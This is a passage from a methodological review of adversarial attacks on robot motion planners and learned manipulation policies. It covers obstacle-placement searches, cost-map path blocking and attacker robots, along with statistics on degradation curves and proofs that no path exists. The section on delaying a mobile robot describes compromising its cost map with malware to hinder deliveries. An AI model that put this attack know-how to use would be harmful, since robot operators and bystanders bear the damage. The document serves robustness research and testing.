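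The 95% failure rate and 90% collision rate come from problems generated with an existing benchmark tool, according to the abstract listed by King's College London. Tang and colleagues got much lower failure rates when they used the planner-failure attack as a baseline. With five boxes, the version that always queries RRT caused between 25% and 60% of runs to fail, depending on the scene and the planner. Those figures include any runs that would have failed without boxes. Part of the difference may come from the goal, since one exact pose is easier to block than a whole region of acceptable poses. The scenes and obstacles may also differ, so the 95% rate can't be assumed to hold in other tests.

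Wu and colleagues also studied whether attacks transfer from one planner to another, and the baseline tests allow a rough estimate of how well they do. Tang and colleagues ran a second version of the attack, which they describe as adapted to goal regions. They say the two versions are mathematically equivalent when the target is RRT, which suggests that the versions differ mainly in which planner they query. The original always queries RRT, while the adapted version queries the planner under attack. They compared the two on PRM* and on BKPIECE, a sampling-based planner that grows trees from both the start and the goal, in three scenes with one, three and five boxes. Across these 18 comparisons, the adapted version lowered the planning success rate by an average of only 2.2 percentage points more than the original.

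In the third scene, PRM* succeeded in 99.0% of runs with five randomly placed boxes. Its success rate fell to 59.6% with five boxes chosen by querying RRT, and to 57.4% with five chosen by querying PRM* itself, so most of the damage came from obstacles that hinder both planners.

This makes Tang and colleagues' explanation for why these attacks are weaker than their own less convincing. They argue that a search built around one planner often overfits to its sampling patterns and misses other routes. But if that were the main problem, querying the planner being tested should have helped much more. In the first scene with five boxes, RRT also still had a success rate of 53.0% under the attack that queries RRT, compared with zero under the heatmap attack.

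Random noise could explain the result at least as well. The attack took about 1,225 seconds per task. At half a second per run, that allows about 2,450 planner runs, or fewer if the boxes slow the planner down. The search has to divide these runs among the candidate arrangements. With 50 runs each, it can compare 49 arrangements, and the measured success rate of an arrangement whose true rate is 80% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With 10 runs each, it can compare 245 arrangements, but the standard error rises to about 13 points. The arrangement with the lowest measured rate may then have scored lowest by chance. The coverage search instead compares sums of heat, which have no such noise once the map exists. It can therefore compare 21,000 positions exactly, although the sum is only a proxy for damage.

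### Delaying a robot instead of stopping it

A deterministic planner such as A* gives the same path every time for the same map, so a search needs only one run per candidate. Szvoren and colleagues use this in their attack on a mobile robot, trying an obstacle at every step of the planned path. A path of 400 steps takes 401 runs of A*, including the run that plans the original path. Trying a second obstacle at every step of every new path would take about 160,000 runs or more. They suggest that a real attacker might use several smaller obstacles that attract less attention, but they test only one obstacle at a time.

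The attacker must know the map and the robot's position and goal, and be able to write to the robot's cost map through malicious software or by intercepting its communications. Szvoren and colleagues consider this reasonable because robots often work in the same place for a long time. Their attacker tries to delay the robot because a late robot is less likely to trigger a defence than one that stops completely. Possible motives include stealing from a delivery robot and harming the company that runs it.

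The search runs while the robot is moving. One process plans the path and starts the robot, and a second runs A* for each step of the path and then inserts the obstacle. If the second process takes too long, the robot may already have passed the chosen position. In simulation, Szvoren and colleagues counted 91.3% of the attacks as successful and attributed the failures to obstacles that were inserted too late or badly placed.

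The delay also depends on when the obstacle appears, which the search does not take into account. It ranks positions by the length of the new path from the start, as if the robot detected the obstacle before setting off. Suppose the direct route is 10 m long and a detour from the start is 14 m. If the robot detects the obstacle at the start, it travels 4 m further. If the obstacle appears when the robot is 5 m along the direct route, the robot may have to go back to the start and take the detour. It then travels 5 + 5 + 14 = 24 m, which is 14 m further than the direct route. Szvoren and colleagues also observe that an early obstacle often causes a smaller delay. A search that tried to predict where the robot will be when the obstacle appears could choose more damaging positions.

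In the simulated warehouse, the search put obstacles mostly in narrow pathways and at corners. It found these places without any map of where paths concentrate, because a blocked passage makes the new path longer. The average delay of 36% comes from these simulations. The largest percentage in their summary of results comes from a separate set of trials with a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, on three small maps:

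| Map | Mean delay | Increase in travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 10.07 s | 86.08% |
| T-shaped wall | 1.57 s | 9.65% |
| Turn | 0.23 s | 1.75% |

In the tunnel, the obstacle sent the robot along a completely different route, while at the turn the robot had an alternative of almost the same length. The planner and the attack were the same in all three trials, so these differences come from the layout. Szvoren and colleagues also conclude that the robustness of A* depends heavily on where the robot operates. They ran each map only three times with the attack and three times without, so a difference of 0.23 seconds in a journey of about 13 seconds could be chance. They still record a success rate of 100% for the turn, so their success rate is a poor measure of damage and the delay is more informative.

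### What each search must know and what it costs

The three searches differ in how much they need to know, and also in what they do with a planner:

| Search | What the searcher needs | Planner runs during the search | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat coverage (Tang and colleagues) | The robot's kinematics and shape, the scene, the goal region | None | 1,251 s once, then 1.27 s per task |
| Planner-failure attack (Wu and colleagues), as Tang and colleagues ran it | The scene, the goal and a planner to query | Many | 1,225 s per task in the original version; in the adapted version, 1,327 s with BKPIECE and 3,978 s with PRM* |
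| Path blocking (Szvoren and colleagues) | The map, the robot's position, the goal, write access to the cost map | One A* run per step of the path | Runs while the robot moves |

The running time with PRM* is long mostly because the planner keeps improving its path until time runs out. Nearly every PRM* run takes the full five seconds, while successful RRT and BKPIECE runs usually end much sooner.

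For a single task, heat coverage takes 1,253 seconds, slightly longer than the attack that queries RRT. From the second task onwards it is faster overall, provided the same heatmap remains valid. A hundred tasks with one heatmap take about 23 minutes, against 34 hours for the attack that queries RRT and more than four and a half days for the one that queries PRM*. If the heatmap has to account for the obstacles in each scene, the time saved depends on how many tasks share a scene. Ten scenes with ten tasks each take about three and a half hours, roughly a tenth of the time the attack that queries RRT needs.

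Working without planner access adds less realism to the attack than Tang and colleagues suggest. They argue that an outsider would not normally be able to query the robot's own planner, but the planners in their tests come from OMPL, an open-source library, so an attacker who knows the robot and the scene could run the same ones on an ordinary computer. The results for PRM* and BKPIECE suggest that even a different planner would often work. The attacker does need to know the scene, and when Tang and colleagues tried the attack on a real arm, a Rokae xMatePro7, they placed the boxes using a model built with the same depth camera that supplied the robot's planning scene. The trial shows that the attack can work with imperfect sensor data, but not that someone with a worse view of the table could do the same.

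Developers testing their own robot can run its planner and directly measure the failures they care about, but each measurement is slow and noisy. They could use the heatmap to shortlist 50 arrangements and run RRT 50 times on each. At half a second per run, this would take about 21 minutes, about as long as the planner-failure attack takes for one task. The shortlist would need to include some arrangements with little heat, or the planner would never be tested in the gap between the two chambers.

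## How fast does planning success fall as the perturbation grows?

An obstacle search returns one arrangement for each budget. If a tester runs the planner on the arrangement for one box, then on the arrangement for two boxes and so on, and plots the planning success rate against the number of boxes, the result is a degradation curve. S(b) is the success rate with a budget of b, and S(0) is the success rate in the unchanged scene. Three measures summarise the curve:

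drop = S(b) − S(0), in percentage points

share retained = S(b) / S(0)

budget to reach s = the smallest b for which S(b) ≤ s.

One system can lose fewer percentage points of success than another but keep a smaller share of its original success rate. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for seven vision-language-action policies under perturbations such as blurred images and delayed commands. UniVLA fell from 79.00% to 39.68%, a drop of 39 points that left it with 50% of its original success rate. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 92.50% to 48.64%, a larger drop of 44 points, but kept 53%. Readers can calculate either measure if testers publish the success rates both without and with the perturbation, S(0) and S(b).

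The budget needed to lower success to a given rate is the easiest measure to picture because it is counted in boxes, but it also depends on S(0), the success rate with no boxes added. A planner that succeeds in 75% of runs on an empty table is below 80% before any boxes are added.

All three measures are specific to the planner, scene, time limit and adversarial search used in the test. Changing any of these can change the curve.

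### From one box to five

Tang and colleagues measured planning success with one, three and five boxes. For each number of boxes and each placement method, they ran all nine combinations of scene and planner 500 times, with each run lasting up to five seconds. In the table, "heatmap" means that the coverage search placed the boxes, and "random" means that they were placed uniformly at random in the same permitted region. All figures are success rates in per cent.

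| Scene | Planner | Random: 1 box | 3 boxes | 5 boxes | Heatmap: 1 box | 3 boxes | 5 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RRT | 88.0 | 87.0 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 31.8 | 0 |
| 1 | PRM* | 81.0 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 80.6 | 38.6 | 0 |
| 1 | BKPIECE | 77.0 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 66.4 | 22.4 | 0 |
| 2 | RRT | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 70.6 | 59.2 | 0 |
| 2 | PRM* | 78.0 | 79.8 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 60.8 | 0 |
| 2 | BKPIECE | 75.4 | 75.0 | 73.2 | 61.8 | 37.0 | 0 |
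| 3 | RRT | 95.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 83.2 | 65.0 | 0 |
| 3 | PRM* | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 71.2 | 47.4 | 0 |
| 3 | BKPIECE | 95.8 | 92.0 | 93.4 | 80.6 | 55.2 | 0 |

Adding more random boxes makes almost no difference. Averaged over the nine combinations, the success rate is 86.0% with one random box, 85.3% with three and 85.1% with five. With the heatmap, the averages are 74.3%, 46.4% and zero. The second and third boxes lower the success rate by about 14 percentage points each, and the fourth and fifth by about 23 each.

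The damage per box grows, even though the greedy search covers less new heat with each box. This is consistent with the early boxes leaving some routes open and the later ones closing them. The growing damage also makes extrapolation risky. In the second scene, RRT's success rate fell from 70.6% with one box to 59.2% with three. A straight line through those points predicts about 48% with five boxes, but the measured rate was zero.

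The greedy search keeps the boxes it has already placed, so the five-box scene contains the three-box scene. Any path that avoids all five boxes also avoids the first three. Adding boxes therefore never opens a new route, although a planner that samples at random could still succeed slightly more often with more boxes by chance.

Tang and colleagues also list the number of boxes needed to bring success down to 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0%. With the heatmap, they report that reaching zero takes between 4.1 and 4.9 boxes in all nine combinations. They don't explain the fractions. Boxes can only be added whole, so in practice it takes five every time. For BKPIECE in the third scene, they list 4.3 boxes to reach 20% but only 4.2 to reach zero, which is impossible if both figures come from a single falling curve.

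### Sampling error and the missing baseline

A success rate p measured over n independent runs has a 95% interval of roughly

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For a rate of 80% over 500 runs, the sampling error is ±3.5 percentage points. The difference between two such rates is uncertain by about ±5 points, because both have errors. The one-box differences for PRM* in the first and second scenes, 0.4 and 3.4 points, could therefore be chance. The other seven range from 8.4 to 27.2 points, too large for sampling error alone to explain easily.

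Five hundred runs is a lot for this field. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and how to evaluate them, reports that a team at the Toyota Research Institute uses 50 runs per condition on hardware and 200 in simulation. The review also reports the team's warning that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, a tester needs about 356 independent runs per policy to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70% with 80% power, so the test would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. By the same kind of calculation, telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,100 runs per planner.

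Noise can also distort the measured budget needed to lower success to a given threshold. For PRM* in the first scene, Tang and colleagues report that 2.5 random boxes lower success to 80%, but with five random boxes the same planner succeeded in 82.2% of runs. Its success rate is close to 80% at all three budgets, so the budget at which it first reaches 80% depends on chance.

The formula breaks down at a success rate of zero, where it gives an interval of ±0. *Physical AI* recommends Wilson or exact intervals for rates near 0 or 1. After 500 failures in 500 runs, the exact 95% interval for the success rate is 0 to 0.7%. This interval describes how often the planner succeeds within five seconds, but it doesn't show whether the perturbation left a path to find. The table's 85.1% entry also looks wrong, because 85.1% of 500 runs is 425.5 successes. Either the number of runs was different or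 the percentage contains an error.

More seriously, Tang and colleagues don't report S(0), the success rate for the scenes without added boxes, so readers can't calculate the drop or the share retained. The rate with one random box is a reasonable stand-in, since going from one random box to five lowers success by less than a percentage point on average. On that basis, PRM* with three heatmap boxes retains 48% of its success in both the first scene (38.6 / 81.0) and the third (47.4 / 98.4). Its raw rate is nine points higher in the third scene almost entirely because it started from a higher rate there. Measuring S(0) would have taken 500 more runs for each of the nine combinations, or at most six and a quarter hours of planning.

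More runs can't make up for having only three scenes. The 500 runs of a planner on one set of heatmap boxes share the same table, clutter and obstacles, so they measure how much the planner's results vary by chance in that scene. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) gives an interval for average performance across environments, but that wider claim assumes that the tester drew the environments independently from the distribution of interest.

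With three heatmap boxes, RRT succeeded in 31.8%, 59.2% and 65.0% of runs in the three scenes, an average of 52%. The margin of error on that average would be about ±2.5 points if all 1,500 runs were independent draws from tabletop scenes in general, but it is about ±44 points if the three scenes are treated as the sample. Even the wider margin understates the uncertainty, because Tang and colleagues chose the three scenes as representative and did not draw them at random.

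*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of learned policies, ran 500 episodes per condition, but these came from only ten tasks with 50 starting states each, so it based its intervals on resampling tasks rather than treating the 500 episodes as independent. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, notes that the effective sample size of an overall score grows with the number of tasks. For a planner, spreading 1,500 runs over 30 scenes would usually be better than running them all on three.

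### What the surviving plans show

A planner may still succeed but produce worse plans, which Tang and colleagues measure in several ways. Clearance is an estimated lower bound on how far a plan stays from collision, measured as a distance between joint settings. Manipulability is the lowest Yoshikawa index along the path. The detour score is the average distance between the path and its starting configuration, also measured between joint settings.

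The clearest signal is the drop in clearance, which occurs in all nine combinations as the perturbation grows from one heatmap box to three. For RRT in the second scene, clearance more than halves, from 0.026 to 0.012, while the success rate falls by only 11 percentage points. A tester who tracked clearance would have had some warning of the collapse at five boxes.

The other measures show a less consistent decline in quality than Tang and colleagues describe. Manipulability rises slightly for BKPIECE in two of the three scenes. The detour score falls for RRT in the first scene, from 2.81 to 2.26, even though there are more boxes to go around. The score is also an odd measure of a detour, because an arm that moves directly to a distant configuration can score the same as one that wanders before reaching a nearby one.

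All three measures are also flawed because they include only successful plans. Suppose half of a planner's runs go through a wide opening with a clearance of 4 units and the other half pass a bowl with a clearance of 1, for an average of 2.5. If a new box closes the gap beside the bowl and those runs all fail, the average clearance rises to 4 while the success rate halves.

Something similar may have happened with the planner-failure attack of Wu and colleagues, which Tang and colleagues ran as a baseline. In the third scene, going from three boxes to five lowered RRT's success rate from 78.8% to 54.2%, but the average clearance of its successful plans rose from 0.020 to 0.025. Clearance also rose for PRM* and BKPIECE. The cause could also be that this attack searches again for each budget, so its five boxes need not include the earlier three. To separate the two effects, a tester could compare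 only the runs that succeed at both budgets, using the same random seeds, or count a failed run as having zero clearance.

Planning time is no more reliable here. PRM* averages between 4.6 and 5.0 seconds in every scene and under every attack, so its planning time can't show whether a scene has become harder. For the other planners, the published averages conflict with Tang and colleagues' statement that they record each failure as five seconds. With one random box in the first scene, BKPIECE failed in 23% of runs. Those failures alone would bring its average to 1.15 seconds, but the published average is 0.50, so some failures must have been left out or recorded as shorter. Reporting the time of successful runs separately, or plotting success against the time limit, would be more useful.

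### Learned policies and a physical arm

Tang and colleagues also tested boxes from the heatmap on two vision-language-action policies. The coverage search used no information about either policy.

| Policy | Placement | 1 box | 3 boxes | 5 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Random | 45.6% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| OpenVLA | Heatmap | 34.0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | Random | 58.6% | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| π0.5 | Heatmap | 47.4% | 14.2% | 0% |

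With one box, the policies' success rates fall by 11 or 12 points. With three boxes, both policies lose about 44 points compared with random placement. The paper defines the success rate over 500 trials, so the one-box losses are much larger than chance would explain. It doesn't state the scene or the success rate without boxes.

Both policies already do poorly with one random box. π0.5 succeeds in more than 90% of unperturbed episodes on common simulated benchmarks, so a rate of 58.6% suggests that it already performed poorly in these scenes before the attack. The curve for a learned policy may therefore start low because the policy is poorly suited to the scene rather than because of obstacles.

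A new box could cause a policy to fail by blocking the arm or by making the camera image unfamiliar. The random boxes help separate these explanations because they also add unfamiliar objects to the image, yet increasing their number from one to five lowers success by only 2.4 points for OpenVLA and 6.4 points for π0.5. The position of the boxes therefore seems to matter much more than their number.

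Tang and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks in the arm's movement are a weakness shared by planners and learned policies, but their baseline results suggest that the two may fail for different reasons. Five boxes placed by querying RRT reduced both policies' success to zero, while RRT itself still found a plan in 48.6% to 54.2% of runs in the three scenes with published figures. If the policies faced one of those scenes, a collision-free path existed and they failed to follow it. An obstacle that only makes planning harder can be enough to stop a policy that has not learned to go around it.

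The physical demonstration used a Rokae arm and boxes fixed rigidly in place. Without boxes, the arm reached the goal region. With one box, the planner could still succeed, but only by a narrow route. With three or five boxes, it consistently found no plan within the time limit, and the robot stopped safely. Tang and colleagues say this closely matches the simulation, but success rates in simulation were still 22.4% to 65.0% with three boxes. The physical results may have been worse because the real scene left the arm less room.

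The demonstration doesn't provide a degradation curve because the number of attempts isn't reported. If "consistently" meant three failures in three attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 0% to 71%.

### Fixed suites and searches

Most robustness tests of learned policies use a fixed suite, which is a list of perturbations that the tester sets in advance and applies to every policy. A search instead looks for a damaging perturbation in the scene at hand. If s(x) is the success rate under perturbation x, and X_b is the set of perturbations that budget b allows, then a fixed suite estimates

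the average of s(x) over the listed perturbations,

and a search tries to find

the minimum of s(x) over all x in X_b.

A search rarely finds the true minimum, so the worst-case success rate within the budget may be lower than the search's curve shows but, apart from sampling error, can't be higher. The average from a fixed suite doesn't limit the worst case in this way, but it lets testers compare policies under identical conditions, which they can choose to resemble the faults they expect in use. The heatmap search shares some of this advantage because it tests all three planners on the same boxes.

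*LIBERO-MOR* applies 22 perturbations to 40 tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Each perturbation has three levels of severity and five random seeds per task, so each policy runs 13,200 perturbed episodes and 200 clean ones. Across the seven policies, success ranged from 79% to 97% on clean episodes and from 39.68% to 62.68% on perturbed ones.

The ranking also changed. AVA-VLA had a clean success rate of 95.0% and CogACT 94.0%, but under perturbation CogACT was ahead, 58.33% to 49.67%. The clean difference is only two episodes out of 200, so the two policies were effectively tied without perturbation.

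That separation depends partly on which perturbations are in the list. Chen and colleagues give all 22 equal weight. One perturbation adds clauses about other objects to the instruction. It reduces AVA-VLA's success rate to about 1%, while CogACT still succeeds in 65.5% of episodes at the middle level. This perturbation accounts for roughly a third of the gap between the two models. A company whose robots receive short, standard commands would have little reason to weight it that heavily.

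Compressing the camera image to JPEG quality 90, a change that a person would barely notice, lowered π0.5's success rate from 97.0% to 74.5%. Slight changes in brightness and small errors in the reported joint angles had almost the same effect. Yet the success rate rose from 75.5% with one stray object in the scene to 93.0% with five, and with 200 episodes at each level, that rise is too large to be chance. Losing more than 20 points to almost any mild change may mean that the policy is very brittle, but it could also mean that the perturbed episodes differed from the clean ones in some way besides the perturbation.

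Results from *LIBERO-RIG* make the second explanation more plausible. This suite changes the robot's hardware and setup, such as the camera mount or the strength of the motor commands, at five levels of severity. Cui and colleagues checked that someone or something had solved every condition: either a controller that knew the fault or at least one of the policies. Averaged over eight policies, success fell gradually:

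| Severity | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 93.2% | 91.4% | 84.5% | 76.7% | 59.1% | 50.9% |

The mildest perturbation lowers success by less than two percentage points. Success at level 3 again varies widely around the average, from 44.8% to 93.1%, depending on what changed.

The two suites give different results for a similar fault. In *LIBERO-RIG*, noise in the hand position reported to the policy had no measurable effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which averaged 96.4% success over errors of 2 to 50 mm. In *LIBERO-MOR*, an error of 10 mm, with 5 degrees of rotation, reduced success for the same type of policy from 92.5% to 52.0%. Cui and colleagues found that a 2 cm error in the controller's own estimate did reduce success, from 96.0% to 47.0%, so the effect depends heavily on where the noise enters the system. But Chen and colleagues also describe their noise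 as a change to the policy's input, so this may not explain the difference between the suites. Neither figure is a safe estimate of the policy's sensitivity until someone runs both versions of the noise on the same checkpoint.

A high LIBERO score without perturbations is also weaker evidence of skill than it appears. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, found that a small model with no language encoder matched or nearly matched the best reported results. A policy can apparently do well by exploiting regularities in the tasks, so a steep drop in success may show only that the perturbation removed those regularities.

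*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 policies with 22 changes made before an episode and 20 made during it. π0.5's success rate fell from 93.3% to 66.7% with changes made before the episode and to 73.8% with changes made during it. The suite also tests combinations of changes. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of episodes with one particular change and 92.5% with another. If the failures were independent, it would have succeeded in about 65% of episodes with both changes, but it succeeded in only 12.5%.

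Curves for single perturbations may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when several occur together. A simpler possible explanation is that the two changes together made seven of the eight test tasks impossible. A policy that always succeeded on the remaining task would score 12.5%, which is close to the 9.2% to 12.9% scored by the five policies tested on this combination.

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the box experiments. It places 6 to 15 household objects in the space that the robot sweeps through during a successful demonstration, but chooses their positions at random. π0.5 succeeded in 70% of clean episodes and 61% of cluttered ones. When success also required avoiding harmful collisions, the rates were 66% and 48%, so clutter reduced success by 18 percentage points instead of 9.

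Their curve also has a different shape. Most of the fall occurs by six objects, and the curve is nearly flat from there to 15, whereas five boxes from the heatmap search reduced every planner's and policy's success to zero. The random choice of positions probably explains part of the difference. The robot can also push a bottle aside and still complete the task, which it can't do with a fixed box, and the policies had trained on cluttered scenes. On a subset of 12 tasks, the success rate of a version of π0.5 trained only on clean scenes fell from 71.2% to 23.8%. Li and colleagues ran no tests with one to five objects, so they have no measurements for the steepest part of their curve, which overlaps with the box experiments.

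## Did the planner fail, or was there no path to find?

Five boxes from the heatmap search reduced every planner's success rate to zero, but a failed planning run can have any of three causes:

- No path exists, because the obstacles separate the arm's start configuration from every configuration that meets the goal.
- A path exists, but the planner did not find it within the time limit.
- The planner returned a path, but the path is invalid because the robot would hit something on its map.

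A planner has a weakness if it misses a path that exists or returns an invalid one. If no path exists, the planner is correct to report failure, and the failure is due to the task and the scene.

A tester can easily recognise an invalid path by running a separate collision checker along it in small steps. When the planner returns no path, it is much harder to tell whether it missed one or none exists. A valid path found by any program proves that the scene is solvable, but repeated timeouts don't prove that it is unsolvable.

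### Five hundred timeouts

A sampling-based planner never proves that no path exists, so a timeout could mean either that it missed a path or that there was none.

If a planner succeeds in a share p of its runs, the chance that n independent runs all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a planner succeeds on average once in 1,000 runs, a tester who runs it 500 times has about a 61% chance of seeing no success (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), even though a path exists. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 runs, or a little over four hours with a five-second limit per run.

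Each zero that Tang and colleagues report comes from 500 runs. They call these zeros "complete occlusion", in line with their definition of a successful attack as one that leaves no path, but the runs show only timeouts. The average planning times in these tests are at or close to five seconds, and timeouts would produce those averages whether or not a path existed.

In the first scene, RRT succeeded in 31.8% of runs with three heatmap boxes. The boxes were in the same places in every run, so a path always existed (assuming the returned plans were valid), and the planner failed to find one in the other 68.2%. By the stated definition, the attack failed. The same is true of all the planner tests with one or three heatmap boxes, because the planner succeeded in some runs of each. Only the five-box scenes may have had no path.

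The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that no path existed. Three planners failing on the same boxes is stronger evidence than one failing, but all three sample at random and can miss a narrow passage. As the number of boxes rose from one to three, the successful plans also came closer to collision. This could mean that the last route was about to close or that it was becoming too narrow to find in five seconds.

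The 500 runs of one planner add up to almost 42 minutes of planning, but they can miss a path that a single 42-minute run would probably find, because each run starts without the samples from earlier runs. Suppose the only path goes through two narrow passages, and a five-second run has a 1% chance of placing a sample in each. One run then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding both, and 500 runs have only a 5% chance of finding the path even once. A single 42-minute run that kept all its samples, and drew them at the same rate, would have about a 99% chance of finding both passages.

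### An optimiser that misses an open route

Vemprala and Kapoor's grid experiment, which places one small obstacle on an open plane, is a much clearer case of planner failure. Unless the obstacle covers the start or the goal, there is a path around it, even where the gradient-based planner fails.

This can happen, for example, when the planner's first guess is a straight line through the centre of the obstacle. Bending the line left or right reduces the collision cost by the same amount, so the gradient has no sideways component and the planner's next step doesn't move the line either way. Vemprala and Kapoor call such gradients ambiguous.

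Other obstacle positions only slow the planner down. Vemprala and Kapoor explain this with the Hessian, the matrix of the cost's second derivatives. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the cost curves in different directions, and its condition number is

κ = λ_max / λ_min,

the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. Gradient descent has to keep its steps short enough for the most sharply curved direction, so it makes slow progress in the flattest one. For the cost ½(100x² + y²), κ is 100. A step size of 1/100 removes the whole error in x at once but only 1% of the error in y, and it takes 459 steps to reduce the error in y to 1% of its original size. If κ were 1, a single step would be enough. The planners in their main experiments use more advanced methods, such as BFGS, which estimate the curvature and correct for much of this. Vemprala and Kapoor argue that a high condition number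 generally slows these methods too, but the effect should be smaller than in this example.

Their attacker is a second robot. Its position a is one of the obstacle positions in the planner's cost, so by moving it changes the problem that the planner has to solve. Ideally it would choose

a* = arg max κ(a),

the position that makes the condition number as high as possible. It can't calculate κ without access to the planner's cost function, so it uses something that it can observe: the angle between the target robot's current velocity and its normal velocity. The assumption is that if the target swerves sharply, the planner's output is sensitive to the attacker's position. For their Bayesian optimisation, Vemprala and Kapoor fit a Gaussian process to these angles, a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain each of its predictions is.

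This is too slow to do while both robots are moving, so they replace it with a rule of thumb:

θ_a = θ_r + 0.5 · Δt · (dθ_r/dt),

where θ_r is the target's direction of travel, Δt is the time between planning cycles, and θ_a is the direction in which the attacker positions itself. If the target is turning left at 40° per cycle, the attacker goes to a point 20° to the left of the target's current direction. The target is probably turning left to avoid something on its right, so the attacker closes in from the other side. Vemprala and Kapoor set the factor of 0.5 by trial, to match the range of the Bayesian optimisation's outputs.

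The main experiments use this rule, so the attack never calculates a condition number. When Vemprala and Kapoor recorded the condition number inside one planner, it occasionally rose very high during attacks. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out other causes, such as local minima.

The experiments used simulations of two planners designed for quadrotor drones, Loco and Fast. The target robot crosses a map crowded with obstacles at constant speed and replans at every step, while an attacker robot that is no faster keeps changing position. Both robots know the map and each other's state. The "higher" setting in the table gives more weight to the collision term in the planner's cost function. Each result comes from 100 trials.

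| Planner and solver | Collision weight | Success without attacker | Success with attacker | Hit the map | Hit the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, BFGS | Default | 98% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Loco, BFGS | Higher | 99% | 53% | 45% | 2% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Default | 84% | 11% | 86% | 3% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Higher | 100% | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Default | 88% | 16% | 82% | 2% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Higher | 100% | 44% | 48% | 8% |

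The last two columns give the collisions with the attacker present. Most are with fixed obstacles that were on the planner's map, so the cause was probably an invalid path rather than a robot blocking the way. When the second robot moved in a random straight line instead of attacking, the target reached its goal in about 90% of 100 trials, so an extra moving obstacle explains little of the drop.

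We can be less sure here than in the grid that a way round was always open. The attacker could briefly fill a gap between two obstacles, and a target moving at constant speed can't stop and wait. The trials also have no outcome for a planner correctly reporting that it has no safe path. Testers could run a second, more thorough planner at each step to find out how many collisions were avoidable.

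On a map with few obstacles, collisions were rare but the solvers needed more iterations. In one sample trial, 40% of Loco's replanning steps and 30% of Fast's took more iterations than the highest count without an attacker. Those steps could time out under a strict deadline, even though the planner would have found a path.

Some newer optimisers refine many initial trajectories in parallel. *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (Li and Dantam, 2024) cites one of them, cuRobo, a 2023 library that runs on a graphics processor. If each attempt failed 90% of the time and the attempts were independent, 20 of them would all fail only 12% of the time. In practice they aren't independent, because an obstacle that traps one trajectory may also trap similar ones. The table's results therefore may or may not hold for planners of this kind. In July 2026 Tang and colleagues still described research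 on attacking planning algorithms directly through the environment as sparse. The only closely related work they named was the attack by Wu and colleagues, which queries a sampling-based planner.

### Showing that a path exists

The simplest remedy for an ambiguous timeout is a longer time limit. Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026), in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, assume that a scene is infeasible only after PRM has searched it for 30 minutes without finding a path, using a sampling method designed to help with narrow passages. That is 360 times the limit in the box tests, but it would have been practical there. All three planners were tested on the same heatmap boxes, so one 30-minute run on each of the three published five-box scenes would have taken 90 minutes.

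If that run had found a path, it would have shown that one existed and that all three planners had missed it. Finding no path would have strengthened the case for a blockage without proving it.

A second planner with different weaknesses can sometimes settle in seconds whether a path exists. A* is a good check on an optimiser in two dimensions because it either returns a path or runs out of grid cells and reports that there is none. It doesn't get stuck in local minima, and the single obstacles that Szvoren and colleagues added mostly delayed or rerouted their robot. But A*'s answer is only as accurate as its grid, and a grid over seven joints would be far too large to search in full. For an arm, a tester could use a sampling-based planner to check an optimiser or a learned policy. It would be less useful as a check on RRT, PRM* or BKPIECE, which are also sampling-based.

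*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) tests planners in simulated driving scenes where an adversary controls other road users. In several examples, the original planner, Plan-R1, collides or comes too close to a collision, while a version trained against the adversary reacts earlier and avoids the failure. Those scenes were therefore solvable, but they are selected illustrations and don't show what share of all the failures was avoidable.

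Testers can also guarantee that a path exists by building the scene around a known solution. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar approach in an earlier training method, asymmetric self-play. One agent demonstrates a task that another agent can't yet do, which ensures that the task is possible.

For the box tests, the tester could run a planner once in the clean scene, record the volume that the arm sweeps through, and rule out every position where a box would touch that volume. The greedy search could then run as before, and every failure would be the planner's because the recorded path would still be open. This requires one planner run and some collision checks. However, the search could no longer find arrangements that block the reserved path and leave only a harder one. A path from an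 ordinary planner probably goes through open space, so reserving it may keep an easy route open. A tester could reduce this problem by repeating the search with several reserved paths, including some awkward ones.

### Proving that no path exists

Proving that no path exists requires a different kind of program. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2025) describes a simple one, which divides the configuration space into cells and marks them all as free. It then samples configurations in which the robot collides and marks their cells as blocked, until the blocked cells separate the start from the goal. This can succeed without mapping every obstacle completely, but the grid grows quickly with the number of joints. At 100 cells per joint, two joints need 10,000 cells and seven need 10¹⁴. The program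 may also mark a gap narrower than a cell as blocked.

Li and Dantam avoid a full grid by looking for a closed surface that separates the start from the goal. They describe the surface by an equation M(q) = 0, and it counts as an infeasibility proof if it meets two conditions:

every configuration on the surface is in collision, and

M(q_start) · M(q_goal) < 0.

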